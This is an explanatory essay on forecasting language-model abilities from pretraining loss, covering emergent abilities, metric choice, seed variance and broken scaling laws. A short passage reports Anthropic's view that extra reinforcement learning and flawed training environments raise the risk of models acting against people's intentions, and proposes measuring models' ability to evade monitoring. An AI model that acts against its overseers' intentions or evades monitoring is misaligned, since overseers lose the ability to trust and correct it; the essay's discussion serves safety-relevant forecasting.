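The worst problem for negative forecasts is that performance on a breakthrough task shows no trend until it starts to rise. A forecaster who has only the flat part of the curve can't tell from it whether the ability is close or far away.

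The same experiments supported both a successful forecast of average performance and a finding that performance on most individual tasks scales irregularly. The two results are compatible, but someone who wants to rule out a particular ability, such as finding security flaws in software, needs the curve for that ability, because an average over dozens of others is little help.

The 39 percent describes how well curves fitted the existing scores of small models, not how often forecasts succeed in general. It also depends on the details of the tests. Lourie and colleagues compared ten of the tasks with results from Magnusson and colleagues (2025), who trained similar models but formatted some tasks differently. CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, was nonmonotonic in Gadre's results but followed a clean curve in Magnusson's, where the questions had more answer choices. BoolQ, a set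 of yes-or-no questions, looked trendless in Magnusson's results only because those models covered a narrow range of losses. Gadre's models covered a wider range and showed a trend. Lourie and colleagues limit their conclusion to current practice because better measurements might make some of the irregular tasks predictable, but a forecaster has to work with the measurements available at the time.

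The text used to measure the loss also matters. Researchers comparing models trained on different datasets have to measure their losses on some common text, and there is no obviously correct choice. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4, a collection of web pages, with models trained on RedPajama, a broader mixture, using CoQA, a test in which the model answers a series of questions about a passage. When loss was measured on C4 text, the RedPajama models reached good scores at higher losses than the C4 models did. When loss was measured on code in 100 programming languages, the order reversed, even though the models and their test scores were the same.

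The likely reason is that C4 contains little code. Models trained on it predict code badly for their general ability, so their scores look surprisingly high when plotted against code loss. RedPajama includes code, and its models get a low code loss without being equally good at answering questions about a story. On another test, HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a short description, the two groups of models fell on the same curve when loss was measured on C4 text but on separate curves when it was measured on code. So the relationship between loss and score depends on the training data, the text used to measure loss, and the task.

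### Why accuracy depends on the wrong answers

Language models with the same loss on the correct answers to a multiple-choice test can differ in accuracy. Researchers commonly treat the listed answer that a model gives the highest probability as its choice. The loss on the correct answer depends only on that answer's probability, but accuracy also depends on whether any wrong answer is more probable.

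Here are invented probabilities for one question with four listed answers. Each row adds up to less than 1 because the model also assigns some probability to other text.

| Model | Correct answer | Wrong answers | Loss on correct answer | Share of listed probability on correct answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.06, 0.05, 0.04 | 2.30 | 40% | Right |
| B | 0.20 | 0.25, 0.05, 0.05 | 1.61 | 36% | Wrong |
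| C | 0.20 | 0.12, 0.05, 0.03 | 1.61 | 50% | Right |

Model B gives the correct answer twice the probability that model A does, and its loss is much lower, but it gets the question wrong because it gives one wrong answer an even higher probability. Model C has the same loss on the correct answer as model B but gets the question right, so that loss alone cannot predict whether a model will answer correctly.

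The probabilities of the correct and incorrect answers to a multiple-choice question can easily rise together as a model improves. A weak model spreads its probability over many continuations, most of which do not resemble an answer. With more training, it moves probability towards plausible answers, including the wrong options that the test's writers chose because they sound right. To predict accuracy, a forecaster has to know how these probabilities rise relative to each other on each question, because an average can hide many questions on which the model's top choice is close to changing.

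Pretraining loss is an even less direct measure of whether a model answers a question correctly, because it averages over every token in a large body of text and only a few of those tokens bear on the question. Each step from that average to a right-or-wrong mark adds information that the loss does not contain, or discards information about how close the model was to the right answer.

One response is to forecast a proxy metric, a quantity related to the score that changes more smoothly, such as the log probability of the correct answer, which Meta's forecast used. The wrong answers' probabilities may also be predictable from scale, in which case forecasters could model them separately and then calculate accuracy. In their 2026 review of this work, Lourie and colleagues credit Schaeffer and colleagues with showing that carefully chosen metrics reduce some of the irregularity in downstream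 scores, but they cite other results, including one from 2026, in which the irregularity remained. A related difficulty arises when the model writes its own answer and the metric gives credit only for an exact match.

A proxy can make a forecast more reliable without making it more useful. For example, a forecaster may accurately predict the log probability that a model will assign to the correct answers to virology questions, but must still convert it into a number of correct answers. If the proxy is smooth because it leaves out the wrong options, this conversion is difficult, since the model's accuracy also depends on those options. Forecasters can at least state the uncertainty, as Hu and colleagues did for task accuracy.

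### The losses that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed

Companies rarely published their losses, so until November 2026 outsiders had little evidence on how loss relates to ability in the strongest models. Then Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released the company's loss figures. Twelve days later Kaplan, first author on the 2020 scaling laws paper, responded with Anthropic's loss curve.

oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a report on a Japanese news site, explains that readers can compare the slopes of the two companies' curves but not their levels, because each company measured loss on its own code. A codebase full of repeated patterns is easier to predict than a varied one, so the same model could have a loss of 0.7 on one company's code and 0.9 on the other's. Comparing slopes also requires some care, because the same improvement in a model may lower its loss by different amounts on different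 text.

The OpenAI series also has weaknesses. Mowshowitz reports a worry that the company did not correct for a change in how its models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI scaling, suspected that the graph's downward bend in 2026 was a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the amount of held-out text is small.

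OpenAI also linked some of the loss values to abilities. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4, and says a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" between about 0.70 and 0.68.

OpenAI connected a loss of 0.76 with research mathematics after seeing what the model could do. No one could have predicted from the loss alone that this ability would appear there and not at 0.85 or 0.65. OpenAI's expectation for the range from 0.70 to 0.68 is a real forecast, but it includes no particular ability, so almost any impressive result could count as confirming it. The forecast also doesn't cover which abilities will still be missing at 0.72.

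Kaplan set losses against scores on AECI, a capability index that Anthropic uses internally. These are the figures for OpenAI's models as oaoage gives them:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

Much of the gap between GPT-4o and o3 came from reinforcement learning, which OpenAI used to train o1 and o3 to work through problems at length before answering. GPT-4.5, a larger model without that training, has the lowest loss of the four but scores 12 points below o3. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140.

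Loss still seems to matter when post-training is similar. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 had o3's kind of reasoning training, and the one with the lower loss scores 10 points higher. Two models are weak evidence, but the result agrees with the earlier studies of base models. The figures are consistent with ability depending on both loss and post-training, with post-training making the larger difference in this period. Mowshowitz draws a similar conclusion from OpenAI's graph, in which GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same loss despite being almost three years apart. He infers that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

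Among models with downloadable weights, Ivanov found that ability at fixed loss rose by 6.9 ECI points a year, while the best scores rose by 13.3. Ability at fixed loss therefore improved about 52 percent as fast as the best scores, with a 95 percent interval from 35 to 75 percent. Ord had objected that measuring loss on code is misleading because recent models train more on code. Ivanov measured loss on code, on web text and on a miscellaneous collection, and got similar results each time. These results are consistent with the reversal on CoQA, because an index that averages over many tests can be stable while the order on a single test changes. Ivanov is unsure whether the 52 percent applies to the leading companies' closed models.

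The same loss can also go with different abilities because some models gain more than others from generating more text. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI reports that reasoning step by step does not lower a model's loss, although such reasoning helps models solve problems. On 5 December 2026, METR suggested that differences in how well models use additional output tokens could explain why OpenAI's loss series broke its trend in 2026 while two capability indices did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) stresses that this is a hypothesis from a note that METR reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports. If the hypothesis is right, two models with the same loss could do equally well on questions they answer at once and very differently on problems that take hours.

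### Whether loss should be the central measure

Pachocki argues that most of the techniques used in modern AI draw on intelligence that comes from pretraining. On this view, reinforcement learning and the software around a model bring out abilities, and the loss shows how much there is to bring out. Raschka similarly holds that pretraining provides knowledge, post-training gives access to it, and the surrounding software lets the model apply it. Lorica points out that loss has also remained useful as a measure while many benchmarks became obsolete. A limit on loss also accounts for algorithms that get more from the same number of operations, which a limit on compute does not.

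Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and that developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. The objections are to using it as a limit. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site, says that, given the figures above, a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable.

Kaplan also objects that companies could easily change their training so that the measured loss gets worse while the model stays just as strong. In an extreme example from Ivanov, a model that never produces the letter Z gives zero probability to any token containing it. The negative logarithm of zero is infinite, so one such token in the test text makes the average loss infinite, even if the model is otherwise extremely capable. A high loss is therefore evidence of low ability only while developers are trying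 to make the loss low, and a rule that rewards high losses would weaken that evidence.

Kaplan's last objection is about safety more than measurement. Kaplan thinks a limit on loss would encourage extra reinforcement learning and so raise the risk of producing models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and 凤凰网 reports that the company has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add models' overall ability after all their training, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

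Kaplan's figures don't refute Pachocki's account of where ability comes from. GPT-4o and o3 could share most of their underlying knowledge, with reinforcement learning teaching o3 to use it better. But a forecast that a model will lack an ability is about what people will be able to get it to do, and the figures show that loss did not limit this. In 2024, someone who knew GPT-4o's loss and its score of 127 might have concluded that a model with that loss could not reach 145. Better post-training later took o3 past 145 with almost no change in loss. Ruling out an ability requires knowing the highest score possible at a given loss, and existing scores show only what developers have achieved so far.

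Eliezer Yudkowsky criticized OpenAI's graph for a different reason. In a remark that Mowshowitz quotes, he says that "not one soul upon the Earth" predicted which capabilities would appear at which losses. This is too strong as a claim about every task, because Gadre's group predicted average error rates and Meta predicted a benchmark score, both from smaller models. But those smaller models could already do part of the task, and Meta also used Llama 2 to help fit the upper part of the curve. Yudkowsky's point is much stronger for abilities that no earlier model had, such as producing new results in research mathematics. Negative forecasts are usually about such abilities, for which the available scores are all near zero and fit many different curves.

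## Whether emergent abilities come from the choice of metric

Some researchers think that scores on hard tasks stay near zero for so long largely because of how people mark the answers. In their view, small models get steadily better at these tasks, but the usual metrics (the rules for turning a model's answers into a score) don't show the improvement. If they are right, a forecaster could see the ability coming by switching to a different metric.

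### Sharp and unpredictable

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that larger models have and smaller ones lack. One of its examples is a BIG-Bench arithmetic test in which models add and subtract three-digit numbers and multiply two-digit ones. The smaller GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, but the 13-billion-parameter version, trained with about 2 × 10²² operations, did clearly better. In LaMDA, a family of Google models, scores rose at 68 billion parameters and about 10²³ operations.

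Wei and colleagues infer from their definition that nobody can predict such abilities just by extrapolating from smaller models. This combines two claims. The first is that the rise is sharp, meaning that the score goes from almost nothing to something substantial over a narrow range of scale. The second is that the rise is unpredictable, meaning that results from smaller models don't show where it will come. A sharp rise can still be predictable. If a student's marks go up by two points every week, the student will switch from failing to passing in a single week, and the teacher can work out in advance which week that will be. Similarly, a forecast that models will lack an ability can still be right when the rise is sharp, if the forecaster knows roughly where to expect it. An unpredictable rise is a bigger problem for such a forecast, even if the rise is slow.

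Flat scores have misled people at least once about whether a model design could do a task at a larger scale. In the Word in Context test, a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing when it had one example in its prompt. GPT-3's developers suspected that the model's architecture or training objective was the cause, and suggested building a different kind of model. Wei and colleagues report that two years later Google's PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters and the same basic design as GPT-3, did much better than guessing.

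### How steady improvement can look like a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many reported jumps in ability come from the way researchers score the answers. They assume that a model's performance on each token improves smoothly with scale. Loss is a negative log probability, so a model with loss ℓ on a token gives the correct token a probability of exp(−ℓ). If ℓ falls smoothly, this probability rises smoothly.

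The next premise is that exact match gives a point only if every token in the answer is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets an answer of k tokens right with probability p^k. The table shows this probability for short and long answers.

| Accuracy per token | Exact match, 10 tokens | Exact match, 100 tokens | Average wrong tokens per 100 |
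|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11% | 0.00000002% | 20 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 0.003% | 10 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.6% | 5 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% | 1 |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% | 0.1 |

When accuracy per token rises from 0.90 to 0.99, the exact-match score rises from 35 to 90 percent for ten-token answers and from about 0.003 to 37 percent for hundred-token answers. The last column shows no jump for the same models.

The remaining premise is that the test has too few questions to measure very small scores, so the weaker models seem to score exactly zero. Schaeffer and colleagues add that researchers often test too few large models. The four public GPT-3 models had 0.35, 1.3, 6.7 and 175 billion parameters. Any rise between the last two would look sudden because no public model lay between them.

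If all this is true of a task, the rise is sharp but predictable. A forecaster who knows the trend in accuracy per token and the length of the answers can calculate the exact-match score. The calculation assumes that errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is false, although their formula still gave curves that resembled the published ones. When errors are not independent, the formula can be far off. For example, it gives an exact-match score of 0.6 percent for any model that gets 95 percent of tokens right in hundred-token answers. But a model that makes five mistakes in every answer scores zero, while one that gets 95 percent of the answers perfect and every token of the others wrong scores 95 percent.

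### Experiments with the metric

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-3 models with two arithmetic tasks, multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. Exact-match scores rose sharply with model size when the answers had four or five digits. The researchers then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct an answer. On this metric, the models improved smoothly. The researchers also added many more test questions and marked them by exact match. On the larger test, even the smallest model scored above chance, and accuracy fell with the length of the answer roughly as p^k predicts.

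Most other models with reported emergent abilities were private, so for these the researchers relied on published BIG-Bench results. Only four of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics showed any emergent abilities in a list Wei had compiled by hand. Two of the four, exact match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92 percent of the cases. Multiple-choice grade gives a point if the correct option has the highest probability.

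This is suggestive, but the 92 percent would be stronger evidence if we knew how often BIG-Bench uses these two metrics. If researchers apply a metric to most tasks, most of the jumps will appear under it, whatever causes them. The remaining cases, just under 8 percent, appeared under two other metrics, but they might still disappear under a smooth one. Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, with about 40 metrics and 10 model families. Some of those tens of thousands of combinations could show a jump by chance.

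"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested the effect of the metric more directly on LaMDA, because its outputs were available. It rescored the tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice grade had jumped, using the Brier score instead, and the jumps disappeared. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities for the options and the correct values (1 for the right option and 0 for the others), so lower is better.

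Their experiments with vision models show most clearly that a metric can create a jump in measured ability. They trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it, and found that the reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks got larger. Then they counted only the images with an error below a cutoff. With some cutoffs, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly as the networks got larger. They saw a similar effect when they gave networks that classify handwritten characters credit only for classifying several images in a row correctly.

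These experiments can't show that the metric caused every jump in language models. Schaeffer and colleagues say they are not claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities. Wei and colleagues had also considered the metric a year earlier, when they measured the loss on the correct answers for six emergent BIG-Bench tasks. The loss improved even among small models whose scores were flat. They concluded that scores can hide progress, but also that they could not predict from the loss at what scale the scores would rise.

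### What a score of zero leaves open

The premise about small tests has a statistical basis. If a model succeeds with probability q on each independent trial, the chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − q)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for q gives the 95 percent upper bound on the success rate, which is the highest rate still reasonably compatible with n failures. For large n, this bound is about 3/n, because the negative natural logarithm of 0.05 is about 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

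A model that fails all 1,000 questions on a test could still have a success rate of up to 0.3 percent. If the answers are 100 tokens long and errors are independent, that rate corresponds to an accuracy of about 94 percent per token. A model that scores zero could therefore already get most tokens right, and its successor could score 37 percent by reaching 99 percent per token. The 0.3 percent bound applies only to the model, prompts and type of question in the test, so it doesn't limit what the next model could score.

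Researchers can measure smaller success rates by writing more questions or by drawing more answers to each one. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses the second approach. Its method, PassUntil, has a model answer a question repeatedly until one or two answers pass, with a limit of around 100,000 attempts. The estimated success rate is the number of passes divided by the number of attempts. If the first correct answer comes on attempt 20,000, the estimate is 0.005 percent, whereas the model would almost certainly score zero on an ordinary test.

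They combined this with a formula much like Schaeffer's. If the loss on each token of the answer falls towards zero as a power law in the number of parameters N, then

success rate = exp(−c·N^(−α))

where c and α are constants. Suppose that a model has a success rate of 0.001 percent and that each tenfold increase in size halves the quantity in the exponent. The next four models then have success rates of 0.3, 5.6, 24 and 49 percent. On a test of 200 questions, the first model would score zero and the second would get about one question right at most, so the ability would seem to come from nowhere. With precise enough measurements, a forecaster could fit the formula to the early models and predict the later ones.

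Hu and colleagues tried this on two series of their own models. They fitted models with 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters and predicted the success rate of one with 2.4 billion:

| Task | Predicted | Measured | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing short programs, first series | 5.987% | 5.990% | 0.05% |
| Writing short programs, second series | 4.402% | 4.279% | 3% |
| Understanding dates | 0.352% | 0.346% | 2% |
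| Guessing films from emoji | 0.311% | 0.261% | 19% |

These predictions came from fitting each question separately, using the loss on the correct answer for questions that small models never passed. The 0.05 percent error reported in the paper's abstract is the smallest of the four. The predictions also covered only a small increase in scale. The largest model was 1.6 times the size of the next one and took about 2.6 times the compute to train, because the amount of training text grew in proportion to model size. The experiment is good evidence that very small scores contain information about how larger models will perform, but it doesn't show that those scores can predict the performance of much larger models.

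The formula also failed on some tasks. Hu and colleagues tested eight tasks that require a model to pick up an unusual pattern from examples in its prompt. On five of them, the success rate grew faster with size than the formula allows. On the other three, the smallest models sometimes had no successes even after 100,000 attempts. There were only 20 questions per task, so the exact shapes of the curves are uncertain. But this kind of error is dangerous when forecasting that models will lack an ability, because a forecaster who fitted the formula to the small models would have predicted too little ability in the large ones.

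The number of steps in a task doesn't easily explain the acceleration either. Hu and colleagues prove that if the success rate on every step follows their formula, growth in the success rate on the whole task will slow down relative to the formula, because the easy steps improve first and the hardest steps then limit progress. They suggest that the acceleration may instead come from larger models switching to a better way of solving the task.

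PassUntil doesn't work on multiple-choice tests, because a model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time. It is also expensive for long tasks. If one attempt at a software project costs $10, 100,000 attempts cost $1 million.

### Rises that remain under a smooth metric

The choice of metric doesn't explain every case. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found cases in which even a smooth metric showed no steady improvement before the jump. They trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and compared their scores on 12 tests with their pretraining loss. On eight tests, scores improved from the beginning. On the other four, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed gradually. These four included MMLU, a multiple-choice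 exam covering 57 subjects, and GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems for schoolchildren.

Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and a similar Chinese exam with two smooth metrics, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score, where lower is better. The probability of the correct option also stayed flat until the loss reached about 2.2. The Brier score improved earlier, but they argue that this wasn't progress on the task. A model that gives each of four options a probability of 25 percent has a Brier score of 0.75. A model that gives option A 70 percent and the others 10 percent each, whatever the question, averages 1.02. It can improve to 0.75 just by becoming less confident. None of the models scored better than 0.75 before the loss reached the 2.2 threshold. LaMDA's smooth improvement on the Brier score needs the same check, since a falling score is evidence of ability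 only once it is below the level of guessing.

Du and colleagues found that scores climbed gradually after the threshold, but the rise was unpredictable from the scores alone, even with a smooth metric. All four tests had about the same threshold, which could help a forecaster who had already seen scores start to rise on one of them. Like other loss figures, though, the threshold of 2.2 doesn't apply to other model families.

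Other researchers have found the same thing. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (June 2026) reports that abilities arise sharply in language models even when the metric is the probability of the correct token. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an overview of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) gives a theoretical counterexample, an artificial retrieval task that a transformer, the usual type of network in language models, can solve at a given difficulty only with a minimum number of layers. This threshold doesn't come from the choice of metric, but someone who knows the minimum can predict which models will fail. Nobody has calculated such a minimum for abilities like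 finding security flaws.

### When identical training runs turn out differently

A scaling curve usually has one model at each size, so it can mislead if luck affects what a model learns. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small models of each size to add numbers, varying only the random seed, which determines a model's starting values and the order of its training data. They trained the models on numbers with up to 35 digits and tested them on numbers with 40. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that could handle the longer numbers and one that mostly could not. As size increased, the share of successful models generally rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. A researcher who trained one model per size would probably have seen a jump too.

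The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues used a smooth metric, the highest loss on any token in the answer. They found a similar split in a more realistic setting. They reset some of the final layers of open-weight Qwen2.5 language models to random values, then trained the models further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up a tenth of the mixture, some of the 80 copies of the half-billion-parameter model scored near zero on MMLU and others scored 25 percent or more. Their losses on the MMLU answers also formed separate groups, but their overall training losses formed a single smooth cluster.

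The experiments used toy models and models with some of their weights reset, because training a large model 80 times would cost far too much. The MMLU result also partly reflects whether models learned the answer format. Guessing would score 25 percent, so the models that scored near zero had not learned to answer with one of the options. It is unclear how often large models split like this on abilities that people worry about.

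If chance affects whether a model learns a skill, a flat curve is weak evidence that larger models will lack it. Suppose that models at three successive sizes have a 5, 10 and 20 percent chance of learning the skill. With one model at each size, there is a 68 percent chance that all three fail. At a fourth size the chance might be 60 percent, and the skill would probably seem to appear suddenly. By the exact version of the rule of three, one failed training run rules out, at 95 percent confidence, only a chance of learning the skill above 95 percent, however many questions the researchers ask that model.

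### Choosing the metric before the ability appears

For many purposes, the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters. A program with one wrong character may not run, and an attack on a computer network either gets in or doesn't. Hu and colleagues object to substitute metrics because a measure that improves steadily does not explain why the score people care about suddenly rises. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best metric depends on what people value. Their argument still helps forecasters who can convert the smooth metric into the all-or-nothing one, as with p^k, but this conversion requires knowing how the errors are distributed.

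A smooth metric is also much easier to find after the ability has appeared. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) note that finding one can be difficult, and they still saw a sudden rise on MMLU and CommonsenseQA when they measured the probability of the correct answer. In arithmetic, researchers can count how many digits a model gets right, but many harder tasks have no single correct answer. Hu and colleagues point out that a problem may have several valid solutions, so the probability a model gives to one of them is not its chance of solving the problem.

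There is evidence that smooth metrics help when a suitable one exists. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites DataDecide, a set of experiments with 25 collections of training text. There, metrics based on probabilities made several popular benchmarks more than 80 percent predictable with 0.01 percent of the final compute. But those experiments were about choosing between training datasets, which is easier than predicting when an ability will first appear, and they used existing benchmarks with known answers.

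The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends changing the metric and the prompts, and also looking for measurements inside the model that change before the visible jump. Researchers have found such precursors for a few simple skills. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports forecasts based on them, but acknowledges that most abilities of concern have no known precursor.

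### Predicting the rise by fine-tuning

Snell and colleagues developed a method that doesn't need a smooth metric. They take models that do no better than guessing on a task when given a few examples in the prompt, and fine-tune them on examples of the task. Fine-tuned models start to do better than guessing at a higher loss than prompted models do, so the ability appears in weaker models. With more fine-tuning examples, it appears in even weaker ones.

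They describe the score as a flat line followed by a rising one:

score = B + A·max(T − loss, 0)

B is the score from guessing, A is the slope of the rise, and T is the loss at which the rise begins. They repeat the fine-tuning with different numbers of examples, D, and fit a curve to the way T changes:

T(D) = C + k·(log D)^a

where C, k and a are constants. Finally, they extend this curve down to the handful of examples that would fit in a prompt. The result is a prediction of the loss at which a model will start to show the ability without any fine-tuning.

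The researchers tested the method on OpenLLaMA, a public series of language models. They made predictions using only the 3-billion-parameter model at various stages of its training, then checked them against where the rise began in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. On all four tests, the prediction was within 0.1 of the true loss. They then removed the later stages of the small model's training to see how early the method would still work. It could predict the rise from models with 4.3 times less compute on MMLU, 3.9 times less on GSM8K, 2.3 times less on CoLA (a test of whether sentences are grammatical), and 1.9 times less on CommonsenseQA.

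A margin of 0.1 in loss can correspond to a large difference in compute. In Besiroglu's refit of Hoffmann's formula, lowering the loss from 2.1 to 2.0 takes more than ten times the compute. Losses in different model families aren't directly comparable, but an error of the full 0.1 could easily be larger than the distance ahead that the method is meant to predict. Many of the actual errors were much smaller. The GSM8K figure also slightly overstates the method's success, because it counts the earliest successful prediction even though a later one, with more data, narrowly failed.

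Snell and colleagues also made a prediction about a harder task, the programming problems in APPS. The three Llama 2 models they tested, the largest with 70 billion parameters, solved between 0.04 and 0.16 percent of the problems. They predicted that the score would start to rise at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion, if Meta continued the series on the same data. Meta never trained such a model, so nobody can check the prediction.

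The method could fail for other abilities. Fine-tuning may help less when a task requires many different skills, as when a model works as an agent over a long period. Fine-tuning also requires training examples, which may not exist for something no model can do. The prediction assumes that the larger model has the same training data as the smaller ones. When Snell and colleagues compared two versions of OpenLLaMA trained on different text, matching them by their loss on a common text, the ability appeared earlier in one version.

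### What flat scores are worth to a forecaster

Schaeffer's argument gives forecasters a reason to look for progress that ordinary tests are too coarse to detect. If the argument applies to a task, a model that scores zero may be close to succeeding. If the results of Du or Zhao apply, even a smooth metric may stay flat until shortly before the rise, or chance may determine which model succeeds first. In either case, repeated scores of zero are only weak evidence that the ability is far away.

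A forecaster can do better by measuring success rates over many attempts, training several small models with different seeds, and fine-tuning the best current models on the task. Failure after fine-tuning is stronger evidence that a model lacks an ability than failure with a prompt alone. Snell and colleagues note that OpenAI predicted GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 times less compute, but on tasks those smaller models could already partly do. For abilities that had not yet appeared, their own method could predict only about a fourfold increase in compute ahead, so a developer whose compute grows fourfold a year would get about one year's warning.

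## Breaks in scaling curves and whether earlier data reveal them

Premise 3 was that neither the loss curve nor the task curve breaks between the last data point and the target. Nobody can check this for models that don't exist yet, but researchers can run a similar test on small ones. They train many models, set aside the results from the larger ones, and check whether the remaining results would have revealed a break. In these experiments, the earlier data often reveal a gradual break but contain very little sign of a sharp one.

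### What counts as a break

A break is the point where the fitted function stops holding, but other things can look like one on a graph. A single odd result may be noise from an unlucky random seed. If so, the average will return to the curve when researchers retrain the same model with other seeds, whereas after a real break the later points stay off it. A loss curve that flattens as it nears its floor hasn't broken either. The invented curve 2 + x^(−0.2) from the discussion of floors bends on logarithmic axes, but one set of constants describes all of it, and subtracting the floor of 2 makes it straight.

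Gradual bends are harder to classify. The slope may change so slowly that any short stretch looks straight. Whether the bend counts as a break depends on the formula, since a bend that departs from a plain power law might already be included in a more flexible one. The forecaster must then ask whether data from before the bend are enough to estimate the flexible formula's extra constants.

Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a flexible formula of this kind, borrowing a shape that astrophysicists already used:

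y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · ∏ (1 + (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ))^(−cᵢ·fᵢ)

Here y is the loss, error rate or other result, and x is whatever the researchers scale up, such as compute or the number of training examples. The symbol ∏ means that the formula multiplies together one bracket for each break. The constant a is the limit that y approaches as x grows, b sets the height of the curve, and c₀ is the steepness of the first straight segment on logarithmic axes. Each break adds three constants:

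- dᵢ is the value of x where the break occurs.
- cᵢ is the change in steepness there.
- fᵢ is the width of the transition, so a small value means a sharp break.

When x is far below dᵢ, the bracket is almost exactly 1, so the break has almost no effect. Far above dᵢ, the bracket behaves like (x/dᵢ)^(−cᵢ), so the curve falls with exponent c₀ + cᵢ instead of c₀. A negative cᵢ flattens the curve or turns it upwards. Without breaks, the formula is the familiar power law with a floor.

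With one break, the formula has six constants, and with enough breaks it can fit any smooth curve, so a good fit to existing points is weak evidence for it. Caballero and colleagues therefore tested it on larger-scale points that they had left out of the fit. Of the five formulas compared, theirs extrapolated best on 69 percent of the image-classification tasks and 75 percent of the language tasks, and no other formula was best on more than 14 percent of either set. In most of these tests, though, the fitted points included the break, so the results show that the formula can extend a curve past a break already in the data, which is easier than predicting a break.

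It did worse when Hu and colleagues used it to convert loss into task accuracy. Even though they gave it the true losses rather than predicted ones, its errors were about four times as large on unfamiliar model families as on new training runs of familiar models.

### The four-digit addition experiment

Caballero and colleagues looked for the limit of their method using a very small transformer trained to add four-digit numbers. They varied the number of training examples from 144 to 1,008 and averaged more than 1,000 runs at each size to remove most of the random variation between runs. Average performance improved slowly up to about 415 examples and then much faster.

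They then fitted the formula to the smaller training sets and tried to predict the results for the larger ones. This worked only when the fit included runs with at least 720 examples, which is more than 70 percent above the number where the break occurred. With less data, a forecaster would have got the rest of the curve wrong, even with some results from past the break.

Noise explained part of the problem. When the researchers replaced the real results with exact values from their fitted formula, which is like averaging infinitely many runs, they could extrapolate from points up to 415 examples, but not from points clearly before the break. This test was easier than real forecasting because the simulated data exactly followed the formula they were fitting, and forecasters don't know which formula is right. Caballero and colleagues conclude that there is currently no way to extrapolate past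 a sharp break that lies far enough beyond the data.

### Why a sharp break leaves so little trace

This result follows from the formula. At a scale x below the break, the bracket lowers the curve by a fraction of roughly c·f·(x/d)^(1/f). A sharp break has a small f, so the formula raises x/d, which is below 1, to a high power, and the reduction is almost zero. The table below compares a gradual break with a sharp one of the same size (c = 2). The percentages show how far the curve, measured above its limit a, has fallen below the line of its first segment.

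| Scale | Gradual break (f = 1) | Sharp break (f = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the way to the break | 17% | 0.000000002% |
| Half way | 56% | 0.02% |
| Nine tenths of the way | 72% | 6% |
| At the break | 75% | 13% |
| Twice the scale of the break | 89% | 75% |

If results vary by 1 percent between seeds, a researcher at half the compute of the sharp break would need about 10,000 runs to detect the 0.02 percent drop, and would also need to know the first segment exactly. A developer whose compute grows fourfold a year would go from that point to the break in six months.

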